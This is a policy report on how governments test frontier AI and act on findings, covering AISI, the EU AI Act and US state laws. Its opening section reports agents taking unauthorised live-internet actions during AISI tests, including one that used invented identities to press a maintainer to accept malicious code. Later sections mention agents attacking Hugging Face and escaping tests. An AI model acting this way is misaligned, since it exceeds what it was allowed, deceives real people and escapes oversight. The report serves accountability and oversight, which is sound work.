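That report describes an accident that shows what direct testing can reveal. While comparing two cyber ranges in late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access to download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

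By these figures, Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI also could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even so, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had seen no clearer case of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

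AISI's staff could read the complete record of every run because the agents worked on AISI's own systems. With only a company's summary of the scores, they would probably have missed the behaviour. Companies can also find such cases themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A government that cannot run its own tests has to wait for companies to look for such cases and disclose them.

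The accident also shows that government testing can be dangerous. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all runs within an hour. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.

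### The bargaining problem

Suppose a unit finds a serious flaw in a model and hopes to test the same company's next model. It values publishing the flaw at 10 and the next test at 30. If publishing would raise the chance that the company refuses the next test by more than about 33 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds 10 and the unit is better off keeping quiet, even if nobody has threatened it.

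A company that refuses testing also risks losing what government testers know about weapons and foreign hackers, which it cannot learn elsewhere, and its refusal can become an embarrassing news story. A unit that tests six companies' models can also keep working after a quarrel with one of them more easily than a unit that depends on two.

There is little public evidence that units have softened findings. In the known disputes, companies limited access or governments limited publication, and in none of them is AISI or CAISSI known to have changed a result to please a company. Anthropic reportedly refused to share a model with AISI in September 2026, but this is weak evidence that it was punishing the institute, because the White House had reportedly asked for such delays. The people who described the halt in CAISSI's publications blamed White House officials.

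In May 2024 AISI published test results for five models with colours in place of their names, which spared the developers embarrassment but left buyers unable to tell which model was which. AISI may have done this to keep companies happy, but the anonymity does not show that any company asked for it. METR, a private tester, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. This is direct evidence that a company controlled publication as a condition of access, although METR did not say that OpenAI had changed the report's conclusions.

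AISI's account of the July tests is evidence against company influence. It named Anthropic and OpenAI models that had behaved badly, even though AISI needed both companies' cooperation for future tests. It also stressed that AISI's own set-up had helped to cause the behaviour and that the public could not buy the models in that form. Those caveats helped the companies, but they were also accurate, so a reader cannot infer from them that the companies put pressure on AISI.

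Earlier drafts, a record of the changes that companies asked for, or testimony from former staff would be better evidence than the lack of a proven case.

### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

Article 91 is one of two articles in the AI Act that let the EU obtain evidence without a company's consent. Under it, the European Commission can require a developer to supply the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether it is obeying the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

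Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a developer's model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test only if the documents were not enough to establish whether the developer was complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

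The detailed rules address several problems that voluntary testers face. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot obstruct a test by slowing the model, and order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

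Neither article makes a developer submit every new model for testing before release, so officials have to choose when to use these powers. They also need enough staff to use what they receive. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the office's safety staff at 40, who have to follow developers worldwide.

According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still prefers to begin with technical dialogue with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This keeps some of the advantages of a voluntary arrangement, but the bargaining is different because a company that stops cooperating can be fined and still have to hand over the model.

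### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. More than 30 companies received a request, and most questions were about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, also described the demands to several Chinese companies as binding, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

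Under the wording of the AI Act, the August letters were probably binding, even though they were "simple" requests. Article 91 requires a developer to answer any request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. Some doubt remains because in EU competition law a company can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined, but it must answer a formal decision. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission also distinguishes between the two under the AI Act, and the courts have not had time to settle the point.

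The companies answered, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

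Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A legal power to demand records does little to help analysts if the company never kept those records.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents during testing, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Some experts think it does not, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. At that point the Commission was only asking for information and had found no breach. The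 campaigners and researchers whose open letter Uuk summarises want it to also check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### Reports to American states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Analysts seldom see such material, because customers have no access to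 models that a company uses only internally.

The threshold for an incident report is high. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may well have fallen outside the law. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to propose extending reporting to more cases of loss of control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

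His advisers delivered their proposals in November. They recommended wider reporting, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to pass most of this into law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Illinois has a similar law.

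An emergency agency or a banking supervisor was unlikely to employ many people who could judge a frontier model. California's office can pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to, and the state's public records law does not cover the reports. CAISSI would therefore have to request reports from state offices that have no duty to share them. California's penalties are also small for the largest companies. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million.

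### Staff who come from the companies

Analysts can depend on companies for their careers as well as for access to models. AISI has advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance for technical skills. The highest salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale is a little below $200,000. AI companies often pay comparable researchers several times as much, including shares, so an analyst may have come from one of them and may hope to join another.

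Many of the best-known officials have moved between government and AI companies. Jade Leung came to AISI from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves spread knowledge that governments badly need and are not evidence that anyone favoured a past or future employer. A unit that refused to hire from the companies would have few experienced applicants.

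The rules that apply to the three bodies are mostly general rules for public servants.

| Issue | AISI: British Civil Service rules | CAISSI: US federal ethics law | AI Office: EU Staff Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings | Staff declare shares that their position could help them profit from; the department can order a sale | Staff may not work on matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption for small holdings of listed shares | Staff may not hold interests in companies dealing with the Commission that could impair their independence |
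| Recusal | Staff declare conflicts and managers decide what they may work on | Staff normally avoid matters involving an employer of the past year, unless an ethics official permits it | Staff report a personal interest and the Commission can take them off the case |
| Later employment | Some leavers need permission for up to two years; the government can impose delays or conditions | Leavers may take the job, but may never represent the new employer to the government on specific matters they handled | Leavers report new jobs for two years; the Commission can forbid those that conflict with its interests |

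American law is the strictest about testers' financial interests, because a violation is a crime. It is looser about future jobs. An official must step aside once she starts negotiating with a company, but before then she can test its model while hoping for an offer. British and European rules let an official's current employer delay or block a move, although a government that did this often would find it harder to recruit.

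Analysts who own shares in AI companies can have a conflict of interest that is hard to remove, because they may be unable to sell until the company allows a sale or lists on a stock exchange. When Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the broad category that includes frontier AI. Selling shares is a clearer protection than disclosing them. A junior researcher who still holds shares may have to avoid working on that company's models, and in a team with only two biologists, this could leave the other with nobody to check their work.

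Secondments make the same problem worse, because a secondee's employer usually expects her back. The main American scheme for temporary exchanges is open to universities, non-profits and other governments, but not to commercial companies. Seconded experts at the Commission normally come from public administrations. British departments can borrow staff from business, so AISI would need to keep any secondee from an AI company away from tests of that company and its rivals.

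### Who selects and pays outside evaluators

Governments could also hand some testing to outside organisations. At present, developers typically choose their own outside testers, so a tester that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each one. Participating developers would still help pay for their audits but could no longer choose the auditor.

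Evidence from pollution auditing supports making auditors independent of the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. These auditors were paid from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The economists changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the pool alone achieved. Checking may also be harder for AI, because two competent testers may reach different judgements about a model's dangers, whereas the second team in Gujarat could measure the smoke again.

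The weak point of the American proposal is that its fee is voluntary. A company that expects an unfavourable audit can decline to opt in, and a clearinghouse that depends on a company's fee may lower its standards to keep that company. A compulsory fee based on revenue or computing power would remove both problems, but Congress would have to impose it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's assessments of models. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, but they do depend on funding from the Pentagon, which is a large buyer of AI. Using them would also lengthen the review, though they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

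California has recently passed two laws on outside evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as Random Lengths News reports. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but registered auditors can still have a reason to please the client unless someone other than the client appoints them.

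The EU has gone furthest in taking that choice away from developers. The Commission itself appoints any outside experts it uses under Article 92, from an open call, a standing list or the Act's scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement. If applied strictly, the contract test could rule out many of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies have been their main customers. The Commission could reduce that problem by giving some evaluators enough regular work that they no longer need the companies' contracts.

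## How findings reach decision-makers, legislators and the public

Even an evaluator with no ties to any developer achieves little if nobody in power reads its findings. After analysts write up a finding, colleagues review it, senior officials clear it, an adviser passes it to the minister, a press office publishes it, and the minister may reply. Someone who dislikes the finding can interfere at any of these steps without showing that it is wrong.

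### From draft to reply

Suppose a risk-analysis unit finds that a chatbot already on sale is likely to help amateurs break into hospital records.

| Step | What can go wrong | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A manager changes "is likely to help" to "could in theory help" | The analysts have the last word, and the unit records every change and who asked for it |
| Clearance | Nobody objects, but nobody answers for two months | A deadline, after which the unit may treat silence as consent |
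| Delivery | The minister's office cuts 40 pages to one paragraph | The analysts write the summary and can brief the minister in person |
| Publication | The report comes out after the health service has bought the chatbot | A publication date fixed in law |
| Response | The minister welcomes the report and does nothing | A duty to respond: a legal requirement to answer the finding, usually by a deadline |

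Review is the hardest step to police because many edits improve a report. In 2002 and 2003 Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist working in the White House, edited drafts of federal reports on climate change. In one he inserted "significant and fundamental" before "uncertainties". Congressional investigators later found that Cooney and his colleagues had played up scientific doubt or played down the human role in warming in at least 294 edits to a single plan. He could have defended almost any one of those edits as ordinary caution. The public learned of the pattern in 2005, when a former official gave the marked-up drafts to the New York Times.

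The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sends its draft report to the agency concerned and usually allows up to 30 days for comments. It prints the agency's letter in the final report next to its own answer, so readers see both sides of any disagreement.

Findings can go unread even when nobody is trying to hide them. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraq's weapons, shortly before it voted on going to war. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

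### The accident board and the duty to respond

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. It opened in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulated the airlines and railways and had sometimes made the mistakes the board was investigating. Congress passed a law in 1974 that separated the board from the department the following year, reasoning that investigators could not do this work properly unless they were entirely separate from every other agency.

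The board has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Engineers from the manufacturer help gather the facts after a crash because they know the aircraft best, but they take no part in the analysis. The members vote on major reports in public and can attach a dissent. When the board sends Congress a budget request, testimony or comments on a bill, no other part of the government may demand to approve the text first.

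If the board makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. In the reply, the secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, some or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for whatever it accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply, which it grades as acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps the case open until it is satisfied or gives up.

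Recipients have adopted roughly four in five of the board's recommendations. That figure probably overstates the effect of the duty to respond, because the board may avoid making recommendations it knows nobody will accept, and because airlines and manufacturers, which have no such duty, also adopt many of them. Adoption can take decades. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended automatic systems to stop trains that pass a red signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, a month after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

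A written refusal of a recommendation is still useful because it records the reasons. After the ValuJet fire, investigators could hold the Federal Aviation Administration accountable for rejecting smoke detectors on cost grounds eight years earlier. A duty to respond to recommendations on AI should go further and require the minister to publish the estimates of harm and cost behind a refusal.

Ninety days is also a long time in AI. If AISI's February 2026 estimate holds, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by about 55% in that period. A law could allow 90 days for ordinary findings and ten for those the analysts mark as urgent, with a limit on how often they may use that label. It could also require a reply from the developer, since only the developer can change the model.

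Another advantage of the duty in the United States is that the transport secretary has to answer the board's recommendations whoever sits on it. Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 makes it doubtful that the law can protect any member from being dismissed.

### The EU's qualified alert

The nearest thing to such a duty in AI law is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model from the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets that test if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent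 Experts* (2026). The second ground lets the panel flag a powerful model that its developer has not declared.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, so a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information. Once it considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, test the model or require changes. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

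The regulation does not require the office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is odd, because the office must give its reasons, and later inform the member states, when it refuses a much smaller request from the panel to obtain documents from a developer. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and matters affecting the EU's strategic interests, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation. The office could therefore close an alert without the public learning that the panel had sent one.

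Panel members also have a financial incentive to do the work the AI Office wants. The Commission pays them only for tasks the office has requested, so an expert who prepares an alert on her own initiative does it unpaid. Members serve for two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew their terms.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, objected to rules that normally give every member state at least one expert and reserve 48 of the 60 seats for Europeans. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could all supply someone who understood the most advanced models. The final list of members includes leading specialists, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research. But an alert needs 31 votes, so the specialists may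 have to persuade colleagues who work on other subjects.

The panel has probably not used its power to issue an alert yet. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026, and neither its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, nor its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions an alert. The panel has found an easier way to have influence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called it to a special meeting on 9 October about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That worked because the commissioner wanted their advice. The panel would need the alert if she did not, and a requirement to publish the reasons for closing an alert would make the power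 much stronger.

### Stated confidence, dissent and appointed challengers

A duty to respond is of little use if the minister cannot tell what the analysts think. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

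British analysts now use a standard scale, on which "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. They state their confidence separately. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50% chance that a coin lands heads, but low confidence in a 50% chance that criminals will misuse a new model, because she has seen only two days of tests. A minister should treat the two estimates differently, since another month of testing might change the second one a lot.

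AISI's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 would have been clearer if it had used the scale. Its warning that AI capabilities "could" outpace human control is compatible with a chance of 5% or 50%, and those odds might justify quite different policies.

When analysts state probabilities as numbers, outsiders can also check their accuracy. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were mostly accurate, and when the analysts' confidence was off, it was usually too low. An AI unit could track its accuracy in the same way on ordinary predictions, such as when a model will first pass a certain test, but not on catastrophes that may never happen.

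In response to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq, the government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, enlarged the Cabinet Office staff who draft assessments for the Joint Intelligence Committee, and assigned a small team to challenge the others' work. Practice had changed by August 2013, when the committee's chairman published a letter about a chemical attack near Damascus. He wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to have been responsible, and that the committee had high confidence in all its judgements except the one about the Syrian government's motive. The 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons had contained no comparable admission. The prime minister still failed to win the House of Commons' support for military action in a vote the same day. There is no good public evidence on whether British assessments also became more accurate.

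American intelligence estimates go further and include dissenting agencies' objections. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's analysts rejected the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Both were right, but the public version reported only that "some" specialists had another explanation for the tubes. It did not name the Energy Department, which knew more about enrichment than any other agency, or include the State Department's broader objection.

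After Israel's military intelligence directorate dismissed signs of the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, it set up a small, permanent review department nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is likely". Its officers read the same material as their colleagues, write papers arguing against the prevailing view, and can send them straight to the head of the directorate.

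Fifty years later, Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, when most of the country's intelligence officers believed that it did not want a war. Israeli journalists have reported that the head of the review department questioned this belief in writing in the weeks before the attack. If so, the unit did its job, but it made no difference. The unit may still have been useful during the other 50 years, since successful challenges seldom become public, but this failure suggests that commanders can get used to a colleague whose duty is to disagree. Similarly, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in a 2001 laboratory study that groups produced more original ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when the experimenters had told that member to play devil's advocate.

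For an AI unit, the American habit therefore looks more useful than the Israeli one. If two of the unit's testers believe a model hid its abilities and three do not, the report should give both opinions and the reasons for them. It should also describe the test that would settle the matter, since a minister can order a test much more easily than she can judge between experts.

### Technology assessment in Congress

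Legislators need a way to get evidence without going through the ministers they are supposed to check. From 1974 to 1995 the US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff by the end and a budget of a little over $20 million a year. Committees asked it to study subjects such as missile defence, genetic testing and nuclear waste. Its reports usually set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

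A board of six senators and six representatives oversaw the office, with equal numbers from each party regardless of which held the majority. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board approved major studies and the release of finished reports, so neither party alone could order a study that suited it. In 1984 a paper for the office concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles, which President Ronald Reagan wanted to build, was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and then kept it in circulation.

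The board did more to protect the office's reports than the office itself. The Republicans who stopped the office's funding in 1995 did so partly to show that Congress would cut its own spending. Some also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, and members of both parties complained that studies often arrived after the vote because they took 18 months or more. Such delays would be a bigger problem with AI, so a revived office would need to produce short papers within weeks as well as long studies.

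The GAO has taken over part of the old office's work. It began technology assessments in 2002 and in 2019 created a science and technology team, which has since published studies of generative AI. The GAO would be much harder to abolish than the old office because it has thousands of staff and Congress depends on its audits. Agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about the GAO's recommendations. The GAO can examine most federal agencies' records, so it could ask why CAISSI stopped publishing. But it has no general power to demand records from AI companies and no testers comparable to AISI's.

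In November 2026, the argument in Congress was more about committees than analysts. AI bills fall under many committees' jurisdictions. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, would have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as a single bill. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

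Two Democratic senators proposed a select committee, a special committee for a single subject. Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján on 24 September, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján cited AISI's tests in which models had acted against real people and organisations, so the institute's published findings had reached a foreign legislature. He argued that informal groups of members could not develop expertise or sustain oversight as a standing committee would. He promised that the new body would complement the existing committees, but Semafor reported that some of their future leaders were lobbying against a select panel in the House to protect their own authority, as Lau and colleagues recount. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris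 Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. He lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position.

Partisan bodies have taken on some of this work. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, declined to reconvene a bipartisan AI task force, and House Democrats created their own commission in December 2025, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the commission's members received unusually large support from AI executives, investors and campaign groups. A group funded by major AI investors endorsed one member, Josh Gottheimer, but he still introduced the bill in November that would make government review of new models compulsory, so industry support did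 not lead him to oppose all regulation. Dividing seats equally between the parties, as the old assessment board did, would not remove the conflict of interest if the industry gives to both.

A cross-party group of more than two dozen representatives formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its members plan to act as a rapid-response team after accidents, drawing on their contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies. Unlike congressional committees, the caucus cannot compel evidence. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control the committees' subpoenas from 3 January 2027. A select committee could use that power to see a classified test or a company's incident records, but its members would still need someone to explain them. Lending the committee a few GAO analysts would be the cheapest way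 to provide that help, and the analysts' future would not depend on whether the committee survives the next change of majority.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report as an independent analysis. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD name advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what might go wrong, how well known safeguards work and where experts disagree. It leaves policy to governments.

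The best-known comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. This lets governments weaken sentences, but it also makes the result hard for them to disown. Governments have less chance to weaken the AI report and can disown it more easily. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. The writers published it anyway, which is good evidence of their independence, but it also meant the country with the most important AI companies had not endorsed the findings.

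The International AI Safety Report still depends on one government, because Britain's AISI provides its secretariat. A British minister could not rewrite a chapter but could stop funding the next edition. The report's writers have no special access to models and summarise published research, much of it by the companies, so they cannot correct a result that a company has not published. An annual edition gives ministers useful background for a decision, but it does not help them with a model due for release next month.

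The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish faster. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it issued a short brief on the incident. Its experts concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They warned that later safeguards might fail once agents could understand and plan around them. The brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages match those that METR, the non-profit tester, had published in August, so the panel seems to have interpreted another body's investigation rather than conducted its own.

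Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the international report and sits on the EU's scientific panel. He is an obvious choice for all three, but a minister who hears the same warning from each should not count it as three separate confirmations.

### Publishing a classified finding

A government deciding whether to publish a finding has to consider who would act on it. Officials cannot brief thousands of hospitals and small firms in secret, so warning them means publishing. If only three companies make the vulnerable equipment, officials can warn them privately, and early publication would mostly help attackers. Software researchers often combine the two methods by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The manufacturer then has time to repair the flaw but cannot keep it secret indefinitely. An AI unit could do the same with a dangerous ability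 it finds in a model, and set the publication date when it first informs the developer.

Some details should stay secret for longer, such as a working method for making a weapon or the identity of an informant. In those cases the public needs a summary that people can use. The following example is invented:

"In November we tested Model X with its safeguards off. Seven of 12 people with basic computing skills used it to take over a copy of a control system found in small waterworks. None of 12 others managed it without the model. We think it likely (55–75%) that criminals will try this within six months, and have moderate confidence in that estimate. One agency thinks this is unlikely, because our copy lacked common alarms. Waterworks should switch off remote access until they have installed the update of 1 December. We have withheld the method and the name of the system's maker, and have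 alerted the waterworks that use the system. An official outside the testing agencies will review that decision on 1 March."

An engineer at a waterworks can act on this finding without learning how to carry out the attack. The comparison with people who lacked the model shows how much danger the model adds, which saying only that it "poses a risk" would not. The developer can check the claim about its product because it knows which version and settings the testers used. Anyone can check the forecast in six months, and the review date prevents information withheld temporarily from staying secret because nobody reconsidered it. The same details would matter just as much if the finding were reassuring. A statement that officials see "no immediate threat" is of little use unless they also say what they tested and how long they expect the statement to remain true.

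Ministers will be tempted to publish a summary that is calmer or more alarming than the secret report. The public version of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq misled readers in this way, and they had no way to notice. Analysts should therefore write both versions and send them together to legislators with security clearances, who can compare them and object publicly if the meaning has changed.

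## Proposed bodies compared on a single case

Analysts can insist on writing both versions only if their jobs are not controlled by people who dislike the finding. Several organisations have published plans for a stronger or more independent unit. The plans are easiest to compare by considering how each kind of body would handle the same awkward finding.

### The published plans

In May 2023, before any of the AI institutes existed, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) circulated a short draft comparing places to put such a body. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who also invests in AI companies, founded this think tank to help the United States compete with China in technology. *Options for an AI Governance Entity* considers a new agency, an office in an existing department and a unit in the president's own office. A new agency would build up expertise but would be slow to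 create, expensive and hard to staff. An office in a department would cost less but might adopt the department's outlook. The president's unit would be neutral between departments but could not regulate anyone directly. The draft gives no costs and does not recommend an option. It covers important uses of AI in each industry, such as medicine, rather than frontier models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from about mid-2025, would enlarge CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department. The new centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and employ 80 to 150 technical staff. CNN put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 in August 2026. The centre would have its own computers, isolated from outside networks and secure against a hostile state, so that testers could run a model from its weights. By law,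 its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence summary and to call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's committees. The centre would have no power to block a release. The author was a fellow on a programme that helps people turn AI safety ideas into policy, and so had a professional interest in a larger institution. The plan suggests that technology companies could share some of the costs, which would make the centre depend on the firms it tests.

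OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes strengthening CAISI, and would have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once the centre had enough staff, developers would have to let it test their most capable models before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI development. The centre could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the tests overran a legal deadline. The paper gives no budget. OpenAI has an interest in the terms, because its own models would be tested and the plan would override state laws on the same risks. The plan would still bind the company more tightly than the voluntary agreements do.

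Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a tougher plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set binding safety standards in five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Its examiners would check each developer, including the models it uses only internally. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model for 72 hours, and for longer if the government asked a court to extend the order. The plan gives no cost estimate and leaves open which government body would do this work. ARI co-founder Brad Carson also helped found Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic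 gave $20 million in February 2026. These links do not show that Anthropic influenced the plan, which would regulate Anthropic too.

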